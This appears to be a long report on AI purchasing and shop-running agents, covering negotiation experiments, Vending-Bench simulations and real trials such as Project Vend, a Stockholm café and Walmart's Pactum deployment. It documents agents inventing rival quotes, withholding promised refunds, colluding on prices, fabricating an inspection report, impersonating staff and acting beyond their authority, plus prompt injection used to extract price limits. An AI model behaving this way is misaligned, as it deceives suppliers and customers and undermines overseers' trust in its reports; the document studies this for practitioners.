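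The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both sides, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of the Opus run and 11 those of the Haiku run, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A purchasing manager who judges an agent by whether its contracts look reasonable may therefore miss a steady loss.

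Instructions to bargain hard had no significant effect on sales or prices, whereas prompts made a large difference in the competition. The results may differ because the competition's entrants set out to write winning prompts, while the employees described their wishes in a chat of less than ten minutes. An instruction such as "negotiate hard" may be too vague to change much.

In the office market, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. A purchasing agent without access to stock records could make the same mistake with castings. Anthropic, which sells the models it tested, calls the project a pilot with volunteers and says the set-up does not reflect how companies should deploy agents.

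### Whether capability or provider decides who gains

The three experiments varied different things, so each answers a different part of this question.

| Experiment | What differed between the agents | Who gained more | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and Xu | Model, role and stated patience | The stronger OpenAI model in both roles; between providers, it depended on model and role | Whether a skilled prompt or a second supplier would change the result |
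| Vaccaro and colleagues | Prompts written by entrants | Friendly agents overall; dominant agents in claiming value | Whether friendliness caused the success |
| Anthropic | Opus or Haiku, assigned at random | Opus, as buyer and as seller | Whether this holds between providers or for business contracts |

Among models from the same provider, the more capable one gained more. Anthropic found this with Opus and Haiku, and Liang and Xu found it when they paired GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.2 earned $931 as a seller and $824 as a buyer, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 and $562 in those roles.

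When agents run on models from different providers, capability poorly predicts how they split the gain from a contract. Qwen3-Max reached contracts almost as valuable as Gemini-3-Pro's when each model negotiated with a copy of itself, but it kept only 21% of the gain when selling to Gemini. Capability therefore mainly protects a company from agreeing to bad quantities or loss-making contracts, and doesn't guarantee a good price from a supplier whose agent runs on another provider's model.

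Other evidence also suggests large differences between models. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a study of consumer markets in which agents varied widely in negotiating skill. Newer models have overtaken those in all these experiments, so their exact rankings are of little use to buyers today. The method is more useful, because a company can run a few hundred practice negotiations with the model it plans to use, in the role it will have, against the models its suppliers are likely to use.

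### Counterparties that mislead or manipulate

In most of these tests, both agents bargained for a good deal. A real counterparty may also lie, apply pressure, pretend to be someone else or try to take control of the agent.

The agents made false claims without being asked to. Liang and Xu had another language model compare the agents' messages with their private reasoning, and it found an invented constraint, such as a nonexistent budget limit, in 9.4% of turns. Nobody checked these labels by hand, so the figure is only a rough estimate. An agent that receives such a claim usually cannot verify it from the conversation. If a seal supplier writes that steel prices have risen by 15%, the pump factory's agent needs a price index or a competing quote to check the claim.

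Open pressure seems less dangerous, at least when the agent is free to leave. The ruthless agent in the competition mostly drove its counterparts away. An agent buying for a factory with only one approved supplier for a part is less free to walk away, so it might concede more. A friendly approach may pose a different risk. The therapist agent's counterparts stayed and kept talking, and a friendly message gives neither an agent nor a supervisor reason to be suspicious.

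Manipulating the agent itself is a newer problem. A language model receives both its company's instructions and the other side's messages as text, and it can confuse the two. Placing instructions in a message so that the receiving agent follows them is called prompt injection. One entrant in the competition used it to make rival agents reveal private information, including the limits of what they would accept. According to MIT Sloan, this agent performed very well, especially at claiming value. The entrant found this method even though the competition was not designed to test security.

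The same weakness could affect a purchasing agent that reads quotes, catalogues or delivery notes, even when it is not negotiating, because any of these can contain text meant for the agent. This follows from how the models read text, but none of the three experiments measured attacks through documents.

The experiments also did not measure impersonation, because the organisers decided who took part. Criminals have long sent companies false invoices in a supplier's name. A clerk who knows the supplier may notice an unusual tone or telephone to ask about new bank details. An agent may do neither unless someone has built the check into the process. It could then agree a price with an impostor that has no seals to sell.

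### What a leaked limit costs

Getting an agent to reveal private information can be serious even if the agent makes no payment, because the most valuable information in a purchase is the highest price the buyer would pay, which economists call its reservation price.

Suppose the pump factory needs 200 seals and could get them elsewhere for $12 each, so it tells its agent to pay up to $12. The supplier would sell for as little as $6. Any price in between benefits both, and if neither knows the other's limit, they might settle at $9. If the supplier learns the factory's limit, it can refuse to go below $11.80, and the agent accepts because the offer is still under $12.

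200 × ($11.80 − $9.00) = $560

The factory has paid $560 more than it might have, and nothing in the contract shows this. An automatic check for loss-making contracts would pass it, because the price is below the limit, the quantity is right and the deal is better than no deal. A spending cap of $12 per seal would not help, because $12 is the limit the agent revealed. If the agent reveals its limit to every supplier, their quotes would all be close to $12, so comparing them would reveal little. The evidence is in the messages, which few people will read for a contract of this size.

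Agents also give information away even when no one is attacking them. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, buyers truthfully disclosed their level of demand in about half of their turns. Buyers with high demand, who had the most to lose, stated it outright in 27% of their turns. Some of this is unavoidable, because an order for 80 units reveals high demand by itself. But a buyer can place an order without stating the most it would pay.

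A company could keep its negotiating limit in separate software and give the agent only its next offer, so that the agent cannot leak the limit. However, the agent may bargain less steadily without it. In a study summarised by Liang and Xu, Chen and Huang (2026) had language models act as suppliers to human retailers and found that the models needed guidance on their minimum acceptable profit to behave stably.

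## Year-long simulations of agents running a business

Most of the negotiation experiments ended with a single contract, but a purchasing agent in a real business deals with the same suppliers for months, depends on its earlier purchases, and may have no one checking what it tells them. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, simulates such conditions in Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a vending-machine business selling drinks and snacks. The agent does much of a purchasing agent's work, including negotiating prices by email, keeping stock and coping with late deliveries.

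### How the simulation works

The original *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether a model could keep a long task on track. In the shortest run by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent failed to stock the vending machine and searched for a support team that did not exist. It then sent notice that the business had closed, and complained when it continued to be charged fees.

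Vending-Bench 2 gives the agent $500 and one simulated year, and scores it only on how much money it has at the end. This version adds suppliers that try to cheat, deliveries that arrive late or never, and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Each model's score is the average of five runs. A single run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. The prompt's instruction is to "do whatever it takes" to maximise the agent's bank balance, with no rules of conduct, according to Claude World (2026), a fan site summarising Andon Labs' findings.

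In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and compete for the same customers. They can email each other, trade goods and send money. They know their rivals are AI systems, but not which model runs which machine, because the agents use human pseudonyms. The web page *Andon Labs*, which covers the company's work for Anthropic, quotes an Arena prompt that threatens the less profitable agents with shutdown.

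Agents can also report a rival to management. In the July 2026 round, every such email got the same automatic reply, that the report "may or may not be acted upon". No one intervened, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

### Two different scores for Opus 5

When agents run the business without rivals, newer models have earned much more than older ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged $5,478, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the record to $8,018 in February 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached $11,182 in July. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, more than five times the record.

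Simple software may still be better than AI agents at managing stock. In *AutoVend* (2026), a related benchmark, agents manage machines at several sites and pay for every restocking visit. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a rule-based inventory policy.

In the Arena round of July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won with about $7,400. Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ended with about $3,200. TechRepublic and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both give $11,182 as Opus 5's result in the competition, but that figure is its record from the game without rivals. This makes it look as if Opus 5 won by outwitting its rivals.

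### False claims to suppliers

Opus 4.6 falsely told a supplier that it was a loyal customer and obtained a price cut of about 40%. It also invented rival quotes for chips. Andon Labs, quoted in Inc. magazine, said the model was "highly motivated to win" and lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds. The model promised one customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it. Futurism reports that it steered rivals to expensive suppliers when competing in the Arena.

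Its successor, Opus 4.7, also lied to suppliers. Andon Labs then found no such deception in Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026. But Claude Fable 5, tested in June, told a supplier that "a competing distributor" was quoting less, although the model had no such quote, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In July, Opus 5 also invented competitors' quotes.

The same tactic would be easy to use in ordinary purchasing. Suppose the seal supplier asks the pump factory for $11 a seal, and the agent falsely replies that another company has offered $9. The supplier comes down to $9.50, which saves the factory $300 on 200 seals. The purchase order shows only the good price, so someone would have to compare the agent's email with the quotes the factory had received to discover the lie.

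The supplier could more easily discover that the agent's claim is false, especially if it knows the competitor. It might then not believe the agent when a production line really is about to stop for lack of seals. A year-long simulation could capture this loss of trust only if its suppliers remember and compare what buyers tell them.

### Price agreements between rivals

The July round shows why competing agents fix prices and why their agreements fail. All three agents bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026).

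Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so one cent can make a large difference. Suppose the three machines together sell 300 bottles a week. If all charge $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and earns $65. If one charges $2.14 and has enough stock, it could sell all 300:

300 × ($2.14 − $1.50) = $192

The others then have a reason to cut their own prices, and the agreement collapses. Across all runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. These counts do not show which model broke the largest share of its truces, because a model that makes more truces has more to break.

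Other agreements held. Opus 4.6 coordinated prices with its rivals at $2.50, or $3 for water. Opus 4.8 raised its main drink prices by about 34% after agreeing to collude, and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), when a rival cut its prices, Opus 4.8 threatened a price war that the rival could not afford.

In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only agent to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also planned to make a struggling competitor depend on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

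Two of the models colluded after writing that they should not. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered presenting an agreement as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, and later proposed setting price floors or dividing products among the sellers. So a model's ability to state a rule is poor evidence that it will follow the rule for a whole year.

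A manufacturer is more likely to be the victim of such an agreement than a party to it. If two seal suppliers' sales agents coordinate their quotes, the pump factory's purchasing agent can choose the lower one without noticing that the suppliers weren't competing.

### Whether misconduct paid

The results as a whole do not support the conclusion that honesty lowers earnings, even though Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned much less.

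| Model, month of report in 2026 | Reported conduct | Financial result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | False claims to suppliers, withheld refunds, price-fixing | Record score without rivals at the time |
| GPT-5.5, April | No deception | Beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena |
| Opus 4.8, May | Price-fixing only, less often than earlier models | Far below Opus 4.7 without rivals; lost to it and GPT-5.5 in the Arena |
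| Fable 5, June | False quote, price-fixing | Below Opus 4.7 without rivals; last of three in the Arena |
| Opus 5, July | Invented quotes, price-fixing, withheld refunds | New record without rivals; second of three in the Arena |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Proposed a price floor and undercut it | Won the Arena |

The public learned of the April result partly from Sam Altman, who had an interest in it as head of OpenAI, the maker of GPT-5.5. According to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), he wrote on X that GPT-5.5 had won with clean tactics. Andon Labs found in June that GPT-5.5 never accepted collusion, which is consistent with his claim.

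Most of Opus 4.8's losses came from poor business decisions. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid over $9,000 for a supplier's "membership". It often left its machine nearly empty, and in the Arena it kept the price of Coke well above its competitors' after sales had stopped. Only its weak bargaining may have been related to honesty. Opus 4.7 negotiated supplier prices about half as high as those Opus 4.8 accepted, and some of that difference could be due to Opus 4.7's lies.

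Opus 4.8 did better when Andon Labs had it reason less before each step. Andon Labs suspects a memory problem. When the record of past work becomes too long for the model's input, software compresses it, and details can be lost. At the highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens, so the record was compressed more than twice as often. The agent also rewrote its strategy document about 100 times per run and kept a dozen overlapping notes. A purchasing agent with the same problem could forget in June why it had stopped using a supplier in March. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping such facts in a database.

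The July refunds also suggest that some misconduct brought little gain. Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 in six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. If the $655 covers the same six runs, GPT-5.6 Sol refunded about $109 per run, or 1.5% of its final balance. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens with no clear penalty. An agent with a single financial goal may therefore break a company's promises for very small sums.

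### Whether the agents were playing a game

The models often write in their reasoning that they are in a simulation. In Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), the AI ethicist Henry Shevlin says that today's models have a good grasp of what they are and when they are being tested. An agent that lies to a simulated supplier may therefore not lie to a real one.

Some of the reasoning supports this objection. Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Andon Labs accepts that a model can excuse its conduct this way when it believes no real person is affected, and warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

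But awareness of the simulation can also improve a model's conduct. Opus 4.8 sometimes considered how the simulation might punish it, and it declined one agreement because collusion was risky and "probably against the rules". In such cases, the test may understate how much the model would misbehave if it expected no punishment. Awareness also does not lead every model to behave the same way. In earlier tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected collusion, saying that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains.

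The transcripts alone cannot settle the question. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, reports significant rates of awareness of being evaluated, which the model does not always put into words. Awareness of being in a simulation may therefore affect a run even if the model never mentions it.

Agents could also use this excuse in real work. Companies test new software with invented suppliers and sample orders, but their live systems also contain automatic replies and placeholder names. An agent that is honest only when it believes a supplier is real may deceive a real supplier that it mistakes for a fake one. The behavior of agents that have run real shops is a more direct test.

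Shevlin thinks that the models people use are less likely to scheme in this way because developers give them final stages of alignment training. This is only partly reassuring, because Opus 4.6 and most of the other models in these tests were commercial products that had presumably been through that training. Sky News also raises the concern that the models are not intrinsically well behaved.

### Bluffing and small samples

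Many human buyers would also bluff to a supplier about having a cheaper offer elsewhere, and some would consider it part of the job. Andon Labs' estimate for people covers only earnings, so it does not show whether agents bluff more often than human buyers. A company may still not want its agent to bluff, because the agent can repeat the same false claim to hundreds of suppliers and the company may have to answer for all of them. Human bluffing also does not excuse an agent that fixes prices or decides not to pay a refund it promised.

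The small number of runs is a more serious problem. Five Arena runs are enough to show that Fable 5 can initiate collusion, but too few to estimate reliably how often it does. Andon Labs therefore ran other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

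Part of the difference may also come from how much the agents communicated, since Fable 5 sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8. After accounting for that difference in volume, Andon Labs found that Fable 5's rate of coordination emails was still more than double Opus 4.8's.

A purchasing manager who reads only the overall verdict of a general safety assessment would learn little about how an agent treats suppliers. In Anthropic's tests of alignment (how well a model's conduct matches what its developer intends), the model behind Fable 5 was roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview. But in Vending-Bench, Mythos Preview was among the deceptive models, while Opus 4.8 was the best behaved of the recent Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports "no new concerning alignment properties", in the same month that the model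 was inventing quotes in the Arena. These statements can all be true, because the assessments cover many kinds of behaviour and invented quotes were not new.

The models' behavior also changed quickly between releases, for the worse as well as for the better. GPT-5.5 never accepted a price agreement in the June runs, and a month later GPT-5.6 Sol proposed one. Several of these models have since been replaced by newer ones, including Claude Fable 5.1, whose *System Card* (2026) Anthropic published in September. A company would have to repeat such tests on the version it plans to use.

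None of these figures can be used to estimate how often purchasing agents deceive real suppliers. The samples are small, and the simulation combines profit as the only goal, a threat of shutdown in at least one prompt, and rivals who can propose illegal agreements by email. Many purchasing departments would give their agents narrower tasks. But a real agent might handle far more messages in a year, so even a low rate of deception could produce many false claims.

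### Goals, instructions and escalation

Vending-Bench scores the agent only on its money, so the agent gains nothing from telling the truth unless lying would lose it business. Many purchasing goals have the same defect. If the pump factory judges its agent only by the price of seals, an invented quote that lowers the price counts as a success. The company could use the prompt to forbid false claims and check a sample of the agent's emails for them, so that it judges the agent on conduct as well as price.

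There is some evidence that explicit instructions help. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, which tests how AI systems behave when they manage other AI systems. A clear instruction not to use coercion reduced the worst escalation in all the models tested. The experiment covered pressure on subordinates, so it doesn't show whether "never invent a quote" would stop an agent from lying to suppliers. Nor does it show whether the instruction would still work after thousands of messages. Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing in its own words and then proposed it later in the same run.

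TechRepublic argues that an agent with a hard financial target and a weak channel for complaints may learn that reports change nothing. This is plausible, but the July results include no comparison with runs in which management answered messages sent to its address, so they cannot show that its silence caused any of the misconduct. Some of Opus 4.8's reasoning suggests that a response might matter. Before joining one price agreement, the model considered whether a rival might report it, and went ahead after concluding that the rules did not forbid the agreement.

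Fable 5 lied to a supplier and colluded with rivals but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model's refusals may have depended on how easily someone could detect the act rather than on how much harm it would do. If so, the agent would behave worse where detection is unlikely. A company that checks the agent's payments but never reads its emails to suppliers would then be checking where it is least likely to misbehave.

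## Field trials, company deployments and past failures

In Vending-Bench, agents could treat suppliers and customers as part of a game. Anthropic and Andon Labs have since let agents run real shops, and several large companies use software to negotiate with their suppliers. The shops are tiny compared with a factory, but their operators have described many of the agents' errors in detail, while the large companies mostly publish their successes.

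### Anthropic's office shop

In spring 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices, decided when to restock and answered customers on the chat platform Slack. People from Andon Labs stocked the shop and secretly played the wholesaler, so this first phase did not test how the agent dealt with independent suppliers.

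Claudius was good at finding sources for unusual products. When an employee asked for a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch goods. But it was bad at making money. When one customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. When employees started ordering tungsten cubes, Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, so it sold them at a loss. For a time, it also told customers to pay into an account that it had invented.

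Correcting the agent had no lasting effect. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. A purchasing manager who corrects an agent in conversation may find that it repeats the mistake unless someone also changes its instructions or software.

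On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. It then claimed to be a person and promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal the next day, after inventing a meeting with Anthropic's security team that explained the confusion. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode. It warns that agents built on similar models may fail for similar reasons, which would be a particular problem in a supply chain where several companies use the same model.

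### Better tools and a supervising agent

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) covers the following months, when the agent, Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now use a web browser to compare suppliers, prices and delivery times. Its stock records showed what each item had cost, and it could collect a customer's money before ordering. The shop opened branches in New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. Claudius still had no means of paying, so a person checked every purchase. The improvement therefore shows only what an agent can do when a person must approve its purchases.

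Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. However, Cash tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item instead of part of it. It refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. In one message, Cash subtracted sales of $2,649.20 from a target of $15,000 and got the answer wrong by $63.55. On some nights, the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

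Anthropic found procedures much more useful. Before quoting for a new product, Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic.

The likely reason is that such a procedure brings in new information. By checking a supplier's website, the agent learns what a cube costs. But a supervising agent sees the same request as the agent below it, and if both run on the same model, they tend to misjudge it in the same way. Anthropic says that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots for this reason. Majority votes in the Beer Game had a similar weakness because they repeated one model's reasoning without adding facts. Another agent, which designed and ordered T-shirts, was more successful than Cash, and Anthropic attributes this partly to its separate job.

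This explanation is plausible, but the trial was not a controlled experiment. Anthropic changed the models, tools and prompts during the same months, and employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts, so nobody can tell how much of the better margin came from procedures.

### Contracts, wages and a false election

The newer models still made serious errors. A product engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed now. Cash proposed that the engineer buy 400 pounds elsewhere in January, after which the two sides would settle any difference from $0.65 a pound. If the price rose to $0.80, the shop would owe $60:

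400 × ($0.80 − $0.65) = $60

Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law, bans such contracts. A spending cap would not have prevented this, because the sums were small. Manufacturers often fix the price of metal or energy in advance, so an agent that proposes creative terms for these purchases could get its company into similar legal trouble.

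Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, but when someone reported thefts from the refrigerator, it offered that person a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

In the third case, Anthropic held a vote to name the new managing agent. One employee claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. Claudius accepted this and, after further suggestions, announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive. The project's overseers had to restore Cash to the post. In a purchasing department, an agent that accepts such claims might also accept a false message that a director had approved an order.

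In the onion and wage cases, colleagues following the conversation noticed the error. Anthropic's staff read these messages partly for fun, and few people would read thousands of routine supplier emails as closely. Anthropic later gave the set-up to Wall Street Journal reporters, who had no reason to protect the business. They talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

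### Inventions to please the customer

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven such machines in the offices of technology companies. They had served more than 500 people and sold over $14,000 worth of goods. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened.

One agent announced a "Happy Hour" and sold $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked for a thousand of these, which meant $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. It also accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1. By its own calculation, it had taken $40 for goods that would cost about $493,000. It cancelled orders after asking Andon Labs for guidance. A price floor in ordinary software would have rejected them from the start.

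The agents also made things up. One, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, described a program it claimed to use to fill shopping carts on Amazon. When an Andon Labs founder doubted this, the agent named the program and listed its technical inputs, but the program did not exist. Another agent, running on the small open model gpt-oss-20b, invented a four-person pricing team.

In the most worrying example for a factory, the gpt-oss-20b agent was asked for the latest monthly safety inspection report on a vending machine. It noted in its reasoning that it had no such file, then sent a made-up link and a summary stating that the wiring and fire protection met the specifications. A planner who asked an agent whether a press had passed its inspection could receive an equally convincing false answer. To guard against this, the factory would have to take the inspection date directly from its maintenance records.

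Andon Labs writes that in practically all the deception it found, an agent invented something to satisfy a customer. In Vending-Bench, agents lied to suppliers to save money. The two settings involved different models and different pressures, as office customers spent months asking for favours, while the simulation rewarded only profit. A purchasing agent faces both pressures, because colleagues want their parts quickly and the company wants to keep costs down.

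Human checks prevented damage outside the company in two cases. In one, a reviewer stopped an email in which an agent asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license its algorithms to a vending-machine business. In the other, people copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. The agent saw only names, so it could not tell the fake account from the real one. No order went out, because a person still had to complete each purchase.

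Andon Labs also used other agents to watch for misconduct. To save money, it showed them only short stretches of conversation, so they often could not tell whether a statement was true. An agent that monitors purchasing emails would therefore need access to the suppliers' quotes as well.

### A shop with employees

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and put an agent called Luna in charge. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, and hired two people.

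Of these trials, the shop is the closest to production scheduling, because Luna also drew up the work rota. At first it scheduled too few people for busy weekend hours, and it changed the plan after a discussion with the Andon Labs team, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian article based on Bloomberg's reporting. Luna also ordered too many kinds of scented candle. The shop had lost about $13,000 by then. Luna calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, but the rent is $250 a day, which leaves about $250 for two full-time workers and all other costs.

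In August, Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna issued warnings and arranged training but took no further action until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. People then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, although news reports presented this as the first time an AI manager had fired someone.

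An agent that forgets a rule and is lenient towards an employee as a result could just as easily forget that a coating needs 24 hours to cure, which seems more harmful.

It is unclear how independent Luna was. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written by the agent, claims that it makes dozens of decisions a day, including orders and staff schedules, mostly without human input. Agents in the earlier machines made up tools and teams that did not exist, so a company should measure an agent's autonomy from records rather than from the agent's own description. People stepped in on at least one important decision, the dismissal. They also formally employed the staff and guaranteed their pay, so no one lost wages because of the agent's mistakes. The shop had still not made a profit by mid-August.

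### A café with real suppliers

In mid-April 2026, Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, run by Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini. The café bought from outside suppliers, unlike the office shop in its first phase. Mona obtained permits, arranged electricity and internet contracts, and opened accounts with wholesalers.

Mona was much worse at routine purchasing. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, it missed its main wholesaler's ordering deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders through a grocery delivery service. One arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off to receive it. Mona also placed ten orders with a single supplier of disposable goods within 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. The bullwhip models had shown how fixed costs lead buyers to order rarely and in bulk, but Mona made the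 opposite mistake of ordering often and ignoring the fixed cost of each delivery.

The agent sometimes ordered more bread than the café needed and at other times missed the bakery's deadline, so the café had to take sandwiches off the menu. Inc. Russia reports that the developers blame the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. As the records grew, earlier orders no longer fit in the window. A basic purchasing program never has this problem, because it adds up open orders in a database.

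Other errors came from a poor grasp of the kitchen. Mona ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove, and suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff warned that they would probably explode. After fresh tomatoes spoiled, it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. The staff noticed these mistakes immediately and put the strangest purchases on a shelf for customers to see. In a factory, a part number for the wrong grade of steel looks much like the right one, so such a mistake might go unnoticed until the parts reached the machine.

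Mona also signed emails to the alcohol licensing authority with the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a person faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did the same under another employee's name. The agent may have thought the order covered only the first employee's name, or it may have forgotten the order. In either case, an email system that allowed only the agent's own name as sender would have prevented the second impersonation.

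Mona's mistakes took up the café's suppliers' time, because it often sent them several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel an order. Willison (2026), a software developer, considers this unethical because the recipients never agreed to take part in an experiment. He argues that a person should approve outgoing actions that affect others. Andon Labs defends its trials by arguing that businesses run by AI are coming anyway and that it is better to study them first under close observation. Both positions would allow a café where an agent drafts the orders and a person sends them, although Andon Labs would then learn less about how agents behave alone.

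The headline about booming business refers to sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor, about $4,700, in two weeks. An Associated Press story in The Durango Herald reported that by early May the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink but had less than $5,000 left from a budget of over $21,000. Much of the money had gone to one-time setup costs, so these first weeks do not show whether the café could eventually cover its costs.

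### Walmart's automated negotiations

The best-known company deployment began in 2021, before today's agents, when Walmart started using negotiation software from Pactum, a California company. According to Fortune (2021), a customer first worked with Pactum's negotiation experts to set targets for price, delivery and payment, the trade-offs it would accept, and limits the software could not exceed. A chatbot then asked the supplier a series of questions and made concessions within those bounds.

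Walmart used a negotiating chatbot for contracts too small to justify much of a purchasing manager's time. In 2023 the company said it had reached deals with about 68% of the suppliers it approached and saved 3% on average, according to Lidovky.cz's *Umělá inteligence nahrazuje už i nákupčí. S revolucí začal řetězec Walmart*, a Czech report based on Bloomberg's. About 75% of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a person, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. These results come from a tightly limited chatbot, so they cannot show how well a modern language-model agent would negotiate.

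The 3% is also hard to interpret without knowing what Walmart would otherwise have paid. In 2021, Pactum charged $600 to $6,500 for each successful negotiation. A contract had to be worth at least $20,000 for savings of 3% to cover the lowest fee, and about $217,000 to cover the highest. A vendor paid for each deal also has a reason to put reaching an agreement ahead of getting good terms.

By 2026, Walmart was using Pactum's agents to negotiate payment terms and price discounts, according to Procurement Magazine (2026). Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) reports, citing Pactum's website, that the software had extended payment terms across thousands of suppliers. In an interview with Procurement Magazine (2026), Pactum accepted that strategic suppliers and major contracts need human negotiators, but argued that most other suppliers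 would get no negotiation without the software.

Longer payment terms save the buyer money by shifting a cost to the supplier. Suppose a supplier sells Walmart $1.2 million of goods a year and agrees to wait 90 days for payment instead of 60. It has to finance about $100,000 more at any time, which costs about $8,000 a year at 8% interest. If thousands of small suppliers accept such terms from an agent, some may later raise prices or cut their own stock. A report of the buyer's savings would leave out both the suppliers' financing costs and these later effects.

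A mistake can also do more damage at scale. According to Pactum's *Capture savings*, the buyer sets the request and the limits once, and agents then negotiate with every supplier in scope. If a manager meant to allow price increases of up to 0.5% in return for longer terms but typed 5%, the error could cost as much as $4.5 million a year across 2,000 suppliers with contracts of $50,000 each. Every deal would be within the authority the company had given the software. The limits for such a campaign therefore deserve as much scrutiny as a single contract worth $100 million, preferably with a trial on a few suppliers first.

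### Claims without an independent check

Other companies let software negotiate. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) names Maersk and Vodafone alongside Walmart and stresses that the contracts are binding, but gives no results. Pactum (2026) says its users include more than 50 of the world's largest enterprises, among them the drug maker AstraZeneca. But uptake is uneven. The retailer Guitar Center told Modern Retail that it still communicates with suppliers through traditional purchase orders and shipping notices.

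Consultancies report larger gains. Bain & Company reports that AI can raise productivity in purchasing by 60% or more and cut costs by a further 3% to 7%. Bain bases these figures on its own experience with clients, to whom it sells advice.

| Reported result | Who supplied it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
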